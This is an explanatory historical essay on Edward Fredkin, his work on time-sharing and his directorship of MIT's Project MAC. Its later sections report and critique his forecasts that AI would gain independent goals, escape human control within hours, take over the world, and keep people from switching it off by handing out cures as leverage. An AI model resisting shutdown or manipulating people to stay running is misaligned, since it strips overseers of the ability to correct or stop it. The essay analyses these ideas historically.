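# Edward Fredkin, Project MAC and his views on machine intelligence

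## What was Project MAC, and what did Fredkin do there?

Edward Fredkin (1934–2023) was an American programmer and entrepreneur. He never finished a degree but became a full professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he directed Project MAC, MIT's large computing research programme, from 1971 to 1974. In the 1960s and 1970s he also argued that machines would surpass people and pursue their own goals, and he later funded prizes in computer chess and automated mathematics. Much of the record of his life comes from stories he told decades later, so it matters who reported each one and when.

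### From the Air Force to MIT

Fredkin dropped out of Caltech in 1954, joined the Air Force and trained as a fighter pilot. He then learned to guide interceptors onto bombers by radar, and in 1956 the Air Force sent him to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, near Boston, to help test a computerised air defence system called SAGE. The system was a year late, so his group filled the time by taking the laboratory's courses on programming and computer hardware. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Ed Fredkin* (2006), Fredkin recalled that everyone else gave up after a week. He stayed for about a year, at a time when the world had only a few hundred programmers. After he left the Air Force in 1958, the laboratory kept him on as an "administrative assistant", the only post it could offer someone without a degree.

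Fredkin wanted to start a company, so he drew up an alphabetical list of possible customers and visited the first, an acoustics firm called Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN). There he met the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who persuaded him to join BBN and teach its staff about computers. Fredkin got BBN to hire two friends, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, as consultants. McCarthy and Minsky together started MIT's artificial intelligence group in 1959.

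The fullest account of what followed is *Programmer of the Universe*, a memoir by Stephen Wolfram, a scientist and software entrepreneur who knew Fredkin for forty years. Fredkin left BBN in 1961 and set up Information International, which made machines that read film, such as film of radar screens, into a computer. By 1964 the firm was doing about $1 million of business a year. He stepped down as chief executive in 1965 and left for MIT in 1968. When the company went public the following January, his shares were worth more than $10 million on paper.

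### How time-sharing worked

Fredkin, Licklider and McCarthy worked together at BBN on time-sharing, a way of letting many people use one computer at once. An IBM 709 cost about $3 million in 1957, so dozens of people had to share each machine. A programmer handed a stack of punched cards to an operator, who ran it in a batch with everyone else's and returned the results later. *A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a student history of MIT's AI Laboratory, quotes the MIT computer scientist Jerome Saltzer on why this was hopeless for AI research: debugging a program took a dozen exchanges with the machine an hour, and batch processing allowed about one a day. In a memo dated 1 January 1959, McCarthy proposed wiring terminals to one computer, which would serve other users while each person was thinking.

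The Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which Fernando Corbató's group first demonstrated at MIT in November 1961, illustrates the method. Every new job got a turn of about one second. A job that did not finish in its turn dropped into a lower queue, where turns lasted two seconds, then into another where they lasted four, and so on. The machine ran jobs from a lower queue only when the queues above it were empty.

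Suppose three people press the return key at the same time. Anna's calculation needs ten seconds of processor time, while Ben's and Carol's commands need a fifth of a second each.

| Time (seconds) | Processor works for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.0 | Anna | Turn runs out, nine seconds of work left |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | Ben | Finished |
| 1.2 to 1.4 | Carol | Finished |
| 1.4 to 3.4 | Anna | Two-second turn runs out, seven seconds left |
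| 3.4 to 7.4 | Anna | Four-second turn runs out, three seconds left |
| 7.4 to 10.4 | Anna | Finished |

If Ben and Carol had queued behind Anna, each would have waited more than ten seconds. Here they each wait less than a second and a half, and Anna loses four tenths of a second. Ben and Carol will now spend a while reading and typing, which doesn't require the processor. These figures exclude the time needed to move each person's program in and out of memory, which was considerable on the early systems.

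All of this depends on taking the processor away from Anna after one second. A processor normally runs a program until the program ends or gives up control, so a program stuck in a loop would lock everybody else out. An interrupt prevents this. It is a signal from outside the program, such as from a clock or a keyboard, that makes the processor stop, record its place and switch to a supervising program. The supervisor can later restart Anna's calculation exactly where it left off. For CTSS, IBM fitted a clock that sent these signals. Fredkin worked on interrupts for a smaller machine, the PDP-1, which the new Digital Equipment Corporation had just brought out and BBN was the first to buy. He devised what Digital called the "sequence break system", and Wolfram credits him with inventing in it what programmers now call asynchronous interrupts. A keystroke could interrupt whatever the machine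 was doing, so the machine didn't have to keep checking every keyboard in turn.

Memory was the other obstacle. The PDP-1 that Fredkin had in mind held 4,096 words, which he could not divide among several users. He told the Computer History Museum that he designed a magnetic drum with 4,096 words around its circumference. The drum traded one word with the main memory on every memory cycle, beginning with whichever word was passing the reading head. In one turn, which took 20 milliseconds, it replaced one person's program with another's. But any error in memory went onto the drum unnoticed. Fredkin learned from his interviewer that the engineer Gordon Bell had done the detailed design at Digital.

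The BBN system was ready in September 1962, according to *Project MAC* (Van Vleck, 2025), a history by a programmer who worked on the project in the 1960s. That was ten months after Corbató's demonstration and, if Wolfram has the dates right, after Fredkin had left BBN. Fredkin was one of several people who made McCarthy's idea of time-sharing practical in those years.

### What Project MAC was for

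In 1962 Licklider moved to the Pentagon to run the new computing office of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). That November, on a train from Hot Springs, Virginia, to Washington, he suggested to Robert Fano, an MIT professor of electrical engineering, that ARPA should pay for a large computing project at MIT. Fano wrote the proposal by New Year. Its goals were to build a computer system that many people could use easily, to expand the use of computers in research and teaching, and to train people for the field. ARPA awarded $2.22 million, and work began on 1 July 1963.

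MAC stood for Multiple Access Computer to the people building the shared system and Machine-Aided Cognition to the AI researchers. MIT called it a project because professors would not have joined a new laboratory if it meant leaving their own. About a third of the resources went to building systems, a third to Minsky's AI group and a third to researchers in other subjects who wanted to use a computer. By 1965–66 the project had 475 people. Much of their effort went into Multics, a successor to CTSS that MIT developed with General Electric and Bell Laboratories. Van Vleck says Multics overran its planned time and cost by about a factor of two.

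Fredkin told another story about how it began. One evening in 1961, he, Minsky and McCarthy were in Los Angeles with nothing to do. They telephoned the chemist Linus Pauling, who was out, and then the physicist Richard Feynman, who invited them over. Feynman showed them an algebraic calculation, nearly 50 pages long, that he, a graduate student and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann had each done, getting three different answers. The question was whether a computer could do it. Fredkin and Minsky sketched a system for doing mathematics by machine and divided up the work. Fredkin would work on recognizing handwritten formulas.

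The evening is well attested, because Fredkin published a version of the story in a footnote to a 1963 article on time-sharing. Its connection with Project MAC is less direct. Wolfram found that the original proposal was for a mathematical system and that MAC first stood for "Project on Mathematics and Computation". But ARPA funded Fano's proposal, which put time-sharing first and drew on an April 1961 MIT study of the university's computing needs. Most likely, the mathematical scheme came earlier and the larger project absorbed it. The scheme survived there as MACSYMA, a program for symbolic algebra.

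Fredkin sat on Project MAC's steering committee from its launch in 1963, while he was still running his company. In 1968 Minsky and Licklider, by then the project's director, persuaded the electrical engineering department to hire him as a visiting professor for a year. He taught a freshman course on problem solving, which the students liked. MIT also needed professors who could sign for the large amount of government grant money then going into computing, so it gave him a full professorship with tenure.

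### The AI group leaves

Project MAC's artificial intelligence group left before Fredkin became director. Chiou and colleagues found several reasons for the departure. Minsky complained that his group was running out of space and that its money arrived too slowly, and his colleagues resented the sums going to Multics. The group also no longer needed the project's computers, partly because of Fredkin. Its programmers were used to having a whole machine to themselves and hated time-sharing. Fredkin got the job of changing their minds. He spent months trying to persuade Richard Greenblatt, the best of them, and placated another programmer by promising that the machine would still serve one person at a time late at night. Greenblatt and his colleagues then wrote their own time-sharing system.

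In 1970 Minsky's group became the MIT AI Laboratory. Patrick Winston, one of its graduate students, remembered that "nothing really changed", but the laboratory was now formally separate from Project MAC. *ITS Status Report* (Eastlake, 1972), a memo on the group's time-sharing system, described the laboratory as an MIT research programme with its own ARPA support. Van Vleck's table of directors lists Fredkin for 1970–71, but Project MAC's own personnel list for that year shows Licklider in charge until June 1971. Fredkin therefore took over about a year after Minsky's group had left, and he never ran the AI Laboratory.

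The mistake is easy to make because Project MAC and the new laboratory continued to share work. During Fredkin's term, Project MAC paid for the development of PLANNER, a programming language that had come out of the AI group, and ran the work jointly with the laboratory.

### The directorship, 1971–74

The best evidence of what Fredkin did as director is the annual reports he edited for the project's sponsors. They show that the project was finishing one large task and looking for another.

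The finished task was Multics. In early 1973 Honeywell, which had taken over General Electric's part in the work, announced that it would sell the system as a standard product. Saltzer (1973), in *CSR Division Annual Progress Report, July, 1972 -- June, 1973*, said this completed the project and the transfer of know-how to Honeywell, though some joint work on security continued until 1977. The division that had built Multics had employed about 28 professional programmers in 1967 and now had six, while its students had increased from two in 1966 to 23. The students studied how to protect information on a shared machine and how to predict its performance.

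Fredkin (1973), in *Project MAC Progress Report IX, July 1971 to July 1972*, announced that after long discussions inside and outside MIT the project had arrived at a "new focus", automatic programming. The aim was a program that would write other programs from a user's description of what they should do. W. A. Martin led a new group that began with business record-keeping, such as inventory control. Its system was to discuss the user's needs, design data files and programs that met them at the lowest running cost, and write the code for an IBM computer. The group was trying three approaches to the design step. In one, the user proposed designs and the machine checked and priced them. In another, the machine searched for a design using rules of thumb, and in the third it treated design as an integer optimisation problem. A second group tried to make it easier to assemble large programs from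 simpler ones.

A year later, in *Project MAC Progress Report X, July 1972-June 1973*, Fredkin (1973) described a reorganisation into four divisions. One, Automatic Programming, included Martin's group, PLANNER and the algebra program MACSYMA, which could by then factor polynomials in several variables. That division came first in Project MAC's report on the second half of 1973. So Project MAC did turn to automatic programming in Fredkin's first year, and the change lasted. It is harder to tell whether this was his idea, since he presented it as the outcome of consultation. Other work of the period also mattered. The cover of the ninth report shows part of a proof by Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer that a certain problem about patterns of symbols is hard for any computer, whatever method it uses.

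The programme shrank while Fredkin ran it, from 325 people in 1971–72 to 294 the next year and 275 in 1973–74. Van Vleck puts the budget at $4.3 million in 1969–70 and $3.0 million in 1973–74, but warns that such figures may be inaccurate and gives none for the years between. If the earlier budget included the AI group's usual third, the group's departure would account for the whole fall. ARPA still paid for the basic programme, with smaller amounts from the National Science Foundation, the Navy, the Air Force and IBM. Fredkin was still reporting to ARPA near the end of his term, when he summarised the project's 1973 work in three pages in *ARPA Contractors Meeting* (Fredkin 1974).

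This record conflicts with the obituary published by MIT CSAIL, the university's present computing laboratory. *Edward Fredkin, MIT professor and Project MAC luminary, dies at 88* describes him as leading the development of time-sharing as director, and working with Jack Dennis on a project that Corbató had begun in 1961. Fredkin did his own work on time-sharing at BBN in the early 1960s. Dennis built a time-sharing system for MIT's PDP-1, demonstrated it in 1962, and used the same kind of swapping drum, but his system was separate from Corbató's project. By 1971 Dennis's group was studying parallel computation, and Project MAC was handing its time-sharing system over to a manufacturer.

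### How far to trust his stories

Fredkin's later recollections of the directorship centred on IBM. He told the Computer History Museum that IBM agreed to give him $5 million over four years to spend as he liked, in return for advice and a licence to use MIT's computing inventions at a fixed royalty. He said he took 23 people to IBM's research centre for a week of briefings on a secret plan to replace its entire product line, decided that the plan was impossible, and argued against it to IBM's senior people in the company's boardroom. IBM cancelled it two weeks later. "So I killed the largest computer development project in the world," he said. In the version that Wolfram quotes, Fredkin took just under 30 professors, and IBM cancelled the plan after ten days.

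Those discrepancies are trivial, but the money is harder to explain. At $1.25 million a year, IBM's gift would have equalled two fifths of Project MAC's budget, yet Fredkin himself named IBM last in his list of sponsors for 1972–73, as a backer of individual projects. IBM certainly paid something, and perhaps the large sums came later or went elsewhere in MIT. Fredkin is also the only source who connects the boardroom debate with the cancellation.

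Wolfram also came to doubt a more important claim. Fredkin had always told him that he was running cellular automata on a computer by 1961. Cellular automata are grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule, and Fredkin came to believe that the universe is one. Wolfram repeated the 1961 claim in a 2002 book. After Fredkin's death, he found among Fredkin's papers a 25-page essay from 1969 that persuaded him Fredkin had not yet seriously run cellular automata when he wrote it. The first trace of the rule Fredkin said he had simulated was in a student's report from June 1970. Wolfram now thinks the 1961 claim is "almost certainly not correct". Fredkin's stories tend to be based on real events, as the one about the Feynman evening is, but his dates, his figures and especially his claims to have been first need to be checked against documents.

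### What colleagues made of him

Licklider and Minsky clearly thought highly of Fredkin, since between them they brought him into BBN's computing work, onto MIT's faculty and close to the centre of MIT's largest computing programme. The computer scientist Gerald Sussman, quoted by MIT CSAIL, used to go to Fredkin's office whenever he was stuck and leave with a handful of suggestions. "Most of the ideas were not good ones," Sussman said, but some were "spectacularly good".

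Wolfram gives Fredkin less credit, writing that he was not "very central to the intellectual activities around Project MAC". He notes that a famous AI Laboratory collection of 191 mathematical and programming tricks from 1972 credits Fredkin with two. Wolfram first met Fredkin in 1982, so he is judging from archives, and the two men disagreed for decades about cellular automata. But the annual reports support his view, since they show other people leading the research groups and Fredkin as an administrator. Fredkin had more influence through conversation. For example, he challenged a student, Roger Banks, to find a cellular automaton with only two states per cell that could carry out any computation, and Banks soon found one.

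Fredkin also opposed the Vietnam War while running a Pentagon-funded programme. In 1972, as an offshoot of his problem-solving course, he founded "The Army to End the War", which planned to organise citizens to threaten a run on the banks unless the United States left Vietnam. Four of the five sponsors listed in that year's annual report were military bodies. Wolfram notes the awkwardness but mentions no consequences, and ARPA continued to fund the basic programme the following year.

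Fredkin gave up the directorship in 1974 to spend a year at Caltech with Feynman, who had become a close friend. By Fredkin's account, they had agreed that he would teach Feynman about computers and Feynman would teach him physics. Michael Dertouzos took over Project MAC, which MIT renamed the Laboratory for Computer Science in 1975. Fredkin returned to MIT that year as a professor and began teaching a course on his own theory of physics.

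## What did Fredkin expect machines smarter than people to do?

Fredkin's physics course and his forecasts about AI grew out of the same belief, that thinking is a kind of information processing. In a magazine profile, *Did the Universe Just Happen?*, Wright (1988) reported Fredkin's view that DNA is digital information, that a mouse is therefore "a big, complicated informational process", and that human thought is information processing too. Wright added that Fredkin believed "intelligence can be mechanized without limit", and dated this outlook to about 1963.

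Fredkin extended the idea to physics. He believed the universe is a cellular automaton, which would make electrons, brains and everything else patterns of information too. Minsky and Feynman admired him but never accepted the theory, and Wolfram told him "countless times" that twentieth-century physics ruled it out.

Fredkin's forecasts about AI don't depend on his idea that the universe is a computer, because a brain could process information even if the universe weren't one. If thinking is information processing, a machine can in principle do whatever a brain does. But the claim that machine intelligence can grow without limit also requires some reason to think that more speed or memory will keep producing more intelligence.

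### The next step in evolution

At the end of his 1963 survey of time-sharing, Fredkin wrote that people were still better than computers at most things, but that computers were steadily becoming able to do more of what only human minds had done. He called AI "a next step in the evolutionary process". He expected people to seem as primitive beside what was coming as the first creature to crawl out of the ocean would seem beside a sabre-toothed tiger. He noted that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had tried to guess which species would evolve from mankind and had also arrived at AI.

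Fredkin took his plan for building machines smarter than people from Licklider. People and computers would first form a close team, each making up for the other's weaknesses, and the team would then work on AI. Once AI surpassed people, he expected human intellect to be of little use for solving problems. His one regret was that people might stop being the dominant species without ever having used their full ability.

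Fredkin assumed that someone would develop AI, so the passage describes AI's place in history rather than arguing that it would come. The passage is entirely cheerful. He mentioned no conflict, no machines with aims of their own and no precautions, and he thought people should be proud to build their successor. By the late 1970s he was much more worried.

### Flying without understanding feathers

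In 1977 Fredkin told the *New York Times* that a thinking machine would take both engineering and science, and that "we already have the engineering". He argued that nobody had to understand everything about people first, saying, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." *Remembering Ed Fredkin*, a recollection by Greenspun, a former MIT student, takes the quotation from the newspaper's obituary of Fredkin.

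The analogy is better than it looks, but it works only if thinking has principles that don't depend on the details of the brain, as Fredkin already believed. McCorduck (2019) used the same comparison in *This Could Be Important*, her memoir of life among AI researchers, and pointed out that one physical principle keeps both birds and aeroplanes in the air. Engineers could ignore feathers because they had learned about lift. Today's AI supports Fredkin's belief, since the people who built it had no full account of how the brain thinks.

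Fredkin probably underestimated how much computing power AI would need. Around 1980 he argued about this with Greenspun, who thought it would take computers 1,000 times more powerful than those of the day. Fredkin thought that a VAX 11/780, a $500,000 machine that carried out about a million instructions a second, might be enough if someone discovered the secret. Greenspun calculated that an Nvidia AI computer at about the same price in dollars now does some 32 billion times as many operations a second, and concluded that they had probably both been wrong. The comparison is rough because the operations are of different kinds, and it doesn't rule out a cleverer method that would run on a VAX, though nobody has found one.

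### Too fast to talk to us

Fredkin's most detailed forecasts are in *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck's history of AI. She began interviewing researchers around Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 1975, so some of what he told her may predate his remark about feathers.

He asked her to imagine two artificial intelligences, Sam and George, standing close together so that they can exchange information quickly. Before you have finished asking Sam what they are talking about, Sam has probably said more to George than all the people who ever lived said in their lives, so Sam can only reply, "Things in general." Fredkin concluded that machines and people would hardly communicate, unless the machines "condescend to talk to us" about something we find interesting.

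He gave no figures, but some rough ones show what he was claiming.

| Quantity | Rough figure |
|---|---|
| People who have ever lived | 100 billion |
| Words each spoke (10,000 a day for 30 years) | 110 million |
| All the words ever spoken | 11 billion billion |
| Time it takes to ask Sam the question | 3 seconds |
| Speed at which Sam must talk | nearly 4 billion billion words a second |

People speak about 2.5 words a second, so Sam would have to talk more than a billion billion times faster to say everything people have ever said during your question. Elsewhere Fredkin spoke of machines "a million times smarter" than people. If Sam talked a million times faster than people, he would say 7.5 million words during your question, about as many as one person says in two years. He would need about 140,000 years to say everything people have ever said.

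The example's arithmetic is therefore greatly exaggerated. His point still holds with the smaller figure, because a three-second question would feel to Sam like five weeks.

Fredkin thought that Sam usually wouldn't bother to talk to us, and would have no way to tell us what he and George were discussing. But Sam might be able to summarise, as people do. Someone back from a year abroad can tell you in a minute how it went, leaving out nearly everything. Whether Sam would bother depends on what he cares about, which his speed doesn't determine. Fredkin also knew from his work on time-sharing that a fast machine can do other work while it waits for a slow speaker.

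More than a billion people now converse with AI systems, which can read and write much faster than people can, so a large difference in speed doesn't prevent conversation. These conversations are weaker evidence about whether a machine that can choose whom to talk to would talk to people. Today's systems answer us because companies trained them to, and none is a million times smarter than its users.

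### Goals of their own

Fredkin told McCorduck that "no matter what we do" there would eventually be artificial intelligences "with independent goals", meaning goals a machine pursues whether or not people gave them to it. He then qualified this, saying there might be a way to postpone or even avoid it, but he didn't know. The only reason he gave for his prediction was that it is very hard to keep a machine a million times smarter than you as your slave.

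That is a reasonable argument about control, because you can't easily tell whether a machine is obeying you if you can't follow what it is doing. But it doesn't explain how the machine would come to have goals that nobody gave it. Great intelligence would make an unwanted goal more dangerous, but something else has to produce the goal. A chess program, for example, can play far better than the people who wrote it and still have no goal except winning at chess.

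One possible source already in print was *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article that drew on interviews with Minsky and others at Project MAC. Darrach imagined a computer with instructions to check that its decisions were good for people. If it could write its own programs, it could presumably write one that overrode the check, even without malice. It would still need some reason to do so, such as a goal that the check obstructed. Darrach was a careless reporter, who called Alan Turing "Ronald", so the article is better evidence of the ideas circulating at Project MAC than of anyone's exact words.

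### A matter of hours

Fredkin told McCorduck that artificial intelligences would advance as far in "a matter of hours" as human society had in tens of thousands of years. If that happened at Stanford, he thought, the university's AI laboratory might suddenly have immense power, and the laboratory, rather than the United States, might take over the world.

The arithmetic roughly works if machines think a million times faster than people, because they would then get through 10,000 years of thinking in about 88 hours. But people also spent those years growing food, building instruments and waiting for experiments to finish, and machines would have to do much of the same waiting. Fredkin also took the speed for granted, when the hard question is how a machine gets from human ability to something far beyond it.

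Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Others in the field told Darrach that the date was optimistic, and many said it would take 15 years. Researchers at Project MAC also reasoned that a computer able to program a computer would soon lead to one that could design a better computer, and so on indefinitely. Under Fredkin, the project took up automatic programming, though with much more modest aims.

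Minsky's date was badly wrong. AI has instead improved over decades, with no jump within hours, though this can't rule one out later.

Fredkin's fear about Stanford is also hard to reconcile with what he said about goals. If nobody can keep such a machine as a slave, the machine has the power, not the laboratory that built it. He could have meant that a laboratory would control its machine for a while and then lose control. But a laboratory that controls such a machine and a machine that nobody controls are different dangers, and a precaution against one may not help with the other.

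### Pulling the plug

Fredkin also did not think people could simply switch the machine off. He told McCorduck that a machine that smart could make sure nobody pulled the plug, "regardless of its real motives". It could "toss us a few tidbits", such as cures for diseases.

This is probably the best of his arguments, because it assumes so little. The machine needs only something that people want, not weapons, robots or bad motives. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, since one whose only goal was to prove theorems would prove fewer if it were off. A friendly machine and a dangerous one might both hand out cures, so we couldn't tell from the cures which one we had. The obvious precaution of letting the machine give advice but never control anything wouldn't help much here, because a cure for a disease is itself advice.

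But Fredkin claimed too much when he said that the machine could guarantee this "under any circumstances". It would have to win over or outwit everyone who could reach a switch, including people who would refuse the cures. His argument shows that people might well not want to switch the machine off, but not that they would be unable to.

People can also lose the practical ability to switch a system off by coming to depend on it, even if the machine isn't clever. Minsky had told Darrach that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is "like cutting off its food supply", and that the Russians were only about three years behind. Darrach noted that the telephone network, the power grid and the airlines would already face breakdown if someone disconnected their computers.

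### Disregard, and the line about pets

None of these arguments depends on machines being hostile to people. Sam ignores you because he has better things to do, and the machine that hands out cures may only want to be left alone. Machines that ignored us could still do harm, for example by using land or energy that we need, but that claim would need a separate argument. Fredkin instead stressed to McCorduck that people would lose contact with the machines and control over them.

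McCorduck recalled in 2019 that Fredkin had expected mature AIs to find humans dull and perhaps to keep them as pets. He may well have said so, but he probably didn't originate the line about pets. In 1970, five years before McCorduck's interviews began, Darrach quoted Minsky as saying, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Fredkin was not the model for Professor Falken, the reclusive scientist in the 1983 film *WarGames*. Walter Parkes, one of its writers, told Wolfram that Stephen Hawking was the inspiration.

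### What his colleagues thought

Fredkin told McCorduck that he couldn't persuade anyone else in the field "to worry this way", and that people got annoyed when he raised the subject. Some said he was right but that mentioning it would do the world a great disservice. Others advised him to wait until it was more obvious that AI was coming. He thought that would be too late, which follows if the change takes hours, but waiting for better evidence is more defensible if it takes years.

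Fredkin's own account makes him sound more alone in his concern than he was. Minsky told McCorduck that "a certain number of people" should be worrying about whether AI would one day be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe. To those who thought poverty and famine should come first, he replied that someone who prepared now might be the only person able to help with a disaster decades away. Minsky had also told Darrach that he had warned the Pentagon officials who paid for AI research "again and again", but they didn't seem to understand.

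Other researchers disagreed with Fredkin for different reasons. Darrach found many, mostly hardware engineers, who thought talk of independent computers was nonsense. Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, took the prospect seriously and wasn't sure he would side with people. He said that if it came to a choice, his loyalties were to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose.

### The intellectual steam hammer

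A later remark of Fredkin's is closer in spirit to his 1963 article. In *Turing's Prophecy*, the text of a June 1995 talk, Kurzweil (2001) quoted him as saying that there have been three events "of equal importance": the creation of the universe, the appearance of life and the appearance of artificial intelligence. Kurzweil, an inventor and AI forecaster, didn't say when or where Fredkin said this. The quotation, which has several cuts, doesn't include any argument for ranking AI so high.

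In the same passage Fredkin tried to reassure people who think for a living. "Humans are okay," he said. "I'm glad to be one." He added that they aren't the best at digging ditches or lifting weights, and that this didn't make him feel bad. The steam hammer had once threatened men like John Henry, the railway worker of American legend, whose whole life was physical work. Intellectuals now faced an "intellectual steam hammer", but he thought they needn't feel threatened. The comparison may comfort someone whose pride is hurt, but it doesn't address the worries he had described to McCorduck, since a steam hammer has no goals and anyone can turn it off.

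## Why did Fredkin think AI could not be stopped, and what did he propose?

If machines could escape human control within hours, the obvious precaution would be not to build them. Fredkin thought this was the one thing people couldn't do. He gave McCorduck his reasons in pieces, which fit together like this:

1. Computers are getting so cheap that almost anyone will soon own one powerful enough for AI.
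2. A gifted person working alone could then build AI in private, and a rival state certainly would.
3. Governments can't prevent this, because they can't license every computer.
4. A country or laboratory that gives up AI therefore doesn't stop it, and only lets someone else get there first.
5. So people should keep working on AI, in a way "that promises to be best for all of society".

Fredkin was especially scornful of licensing. He said you might prevent AI if you suddenly made any use of electricity a capital offence everywhere in the world. He thought anything milder would fail, because people would soon be able to build AI without a big government-funded laboratory.

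The weak point in Fredkin's argument is the step from "someone will build it" to "we should carry on". It can matter a great deal who builds a dangerous thing and when, and a ban that only slows the work may buy time to prepare. Biological weapons are a fair comparison, since a small laboratory can make them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a treaty renouncing them. The Soviet Union then secretly enlarged its programme, as Fredkin would have predicted, but the United States, which had already given up its own, came to no obvious harm by abstaining. Fredkin could reply that AI is different because whoever gets it first might gain immense power at once. His argument against abstaining therefore depends heavily on his belief in a very fast takeoff.

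### The paper boy's computer

Fredkin told McCorduck that a five-dollar machine was already better than one that had cost five million dollars twenty years earlier, and that a paper boy would soon be able to buy the hardware for AI with a month's earnings. Fredkin had delivered papers himself. He told the Computer History Museum that at 16 he got up at two or three every morning to deliver them by car, and made several hundred dollars a month.

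A fall from five million dollars to five in twenty years means the price of computing halved every year. The five dollars was probably an exaggeration, since the Altair, the first popular home computer, cost about $400 as a kit in 1975. But the trend was real and lasted: Greenspun's comparison of a VAX with a modern Nvidia machine at the same price implies that computing per dollar doubled about every 15 months for four decades.

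Fredkin wrongly treated the amount of computing that AI needs as fixed, so he expected falling prices to eventually bring it within anyone's reach. Developers have instead kept using more. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, has about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). Some of that will go on serving customers rather than training models, but an ordinary person could not compete with spending on that scale. AI did outgrow government-funded laboratories, as Fredkin expected, but the leading work moved to a few very rich companies.

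Yet the paper boy can have a good AI without training one, because some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A month later it led the open-weight models in one independent ranking, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The largest such models are too big for a home computer, since a trillion parameters stored at half a byte each fill 500 gigabytes of memory. But smaller ones run on a laptop, and anyone with a little money can rent a bigger machine by the hour.

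Fredkin had said that his lone genius would be "relying on what others do", and such a person can now start from an open-weight model with most of the work already done. The most capable models still come from a few companies with enormous data centres, which a government can find and inspect. Licensing the largest data centres is much more practical than licensing every computer, which is as hopeless as Fredkin said. But it won't help with a model whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall all the copies.

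### Would the Russians have built it?

Fredkin told McCorduck that the Russians were "working on it like crazy". He didn't think they were evil. He thought they had realized, as he had, that the first person to build a machine with great influence over the world might be "some mad scientist living in the mountains of Ecuador". If he was right, both superpowers were building AI partly because they feared the same third party. That would have been a good reason to work together, but Fredkin used it only to show that neither would stop.

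The Soviet Union did have AI researchers, but Fredkin probably overestimated their ambitions. *Soviet scientific programme on AI*, a history of that research, describes researchers who hoped to make Soviet management more rational. Germogen Pospelov, who did most to establish the field, told the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1986 that AI in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist", even while arguing for its development. This was about a decade after Fredkin's interview, and Pospelov may have been reassuring sceptics, but he doesn't seem to have been racing to build a superhuman machine.

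### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, Fredkin's colleague at MIT, wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot, and then became the best-known critic of AI from inside computer science. Fredkin told McCorduck that what Weizenbaum wanted was impossible because it meant "bringing time to a halt".

Weizenbaum actually asked for something narrower. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should keep computers out of certain work even if computers could do it. Since nobody knew how to make a computer wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". For example, he objected to replacing psychotherapists with programs, and to research on speech recognition, which he feared would make it easy for governments to listen in on phone calls. He wanted researchers to take responsibility for such choices and sometimes to refuse. He told people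 who said the technology was coming anyway that the myth of inevitability is "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience".

SNAC's *McCorduck, Pamela, 1940-*, an entry in an online directory of archives, dates McCorduck's interviews to 1974 and 1975, so Fredkin was probably responding to what he had heard from Weizenbaum around MIT rather than to his book. Researchers were already arguing about their responsibilities. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, describes a 1972 meeting at Lake Como in Italy where ten researchers, including McCarthy, discussed the social implications of their work and took contradictory positions.

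Fredkin's reply misses most of Weizenbaum's point. Fredkin predicted what the world would do, while Weizenbaum said what a decent researcher should do, so both could be right. Refusing to work on telephone surveillance may not prevent it, but that doesn't oblige anyone to build it. Fredkin could have answered that if careful people refuse, careless ones will do the work. That argument is serious only if the careful people who stay can change how the work is done. By his own account, Fredkin had stayed and hadn't persuaded anyone else in the field even to worry.

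### Asking the machine, and guarding against it

Fredkin also worried that people might destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or "a new kind of biological hazard". He thought they could survive, but probably wouldn't unless many people consciously tried to avoid disaster. McCarthy's solution, as Fredkin described it, was to ask an artificial intelligence what to do. Fredkin objected that this "presumes the good guys have it first", and they might not. He also didn't think anyone could count on switching the machine off.

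But Fredkin's own remedy has the same weakness, because it also presumes that the good guys have AI first. He said that the only way to find out about the mad scientist in Ecuador would be to have another artificial intelligence looking for him, and that society's means of protecting itself were "the very same things we're protecting ourselves against". A defensive AI built after the hostile one would be no use, especially if the hostile one needs only hours to become unbeatable.

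The guard would also be dangerous. Fredkin thought that people couldn't keep a far more intelligent machine as their slave, and he gave no reason why a guard would be any more obedient. A guard could be safer if it were much less capable than the machines it was looking for. A simple program can detect that a building is using as much electricity as a town. That might work today, when training a leading model takes a huge data centre, but not in the future Fredkin described, where the scientist has the same cheap computer as everyone else. To find him, the guard would have to monitor what everybody did with their computers, and Fredkin didn't discuss who would control such a system or whether people would accept it.

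### What he proposed

Fredkin gave McCorduck a principle for developing AI itself, but no plan for following it. He said people should be "reasonable about how you bring AI about" and should do the work for all of society, "not just for some singular mad genius". He didn't say who would decide what was best for society, or who would pay. He also didn't say whether researchers should publish their results, which would help a lone genius who depends on other people's work, or keep them secret, which would leave out most of society.

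No written plan by Fredkin for an international AI laboratory or agreement has been found. Wolfram, who went through many of Fredkin's papers, found plenty of other schemes for the world, including the "Intermon", which was meant to provide a stable global medium of exchange, and an "algorithmic plan" to prevent a third world war. Fredkin worried seriously about war, and in 1970 he bought a Caribbean island where he assumed, probably wrongly, that nuclear fallout wouldn't reach him. A plan for AI may still be in MIT's *Edward Fredkin papers*, some of which are online, or in the full interviews, which McCorduck says are in Carnegie Mellon University's archives.

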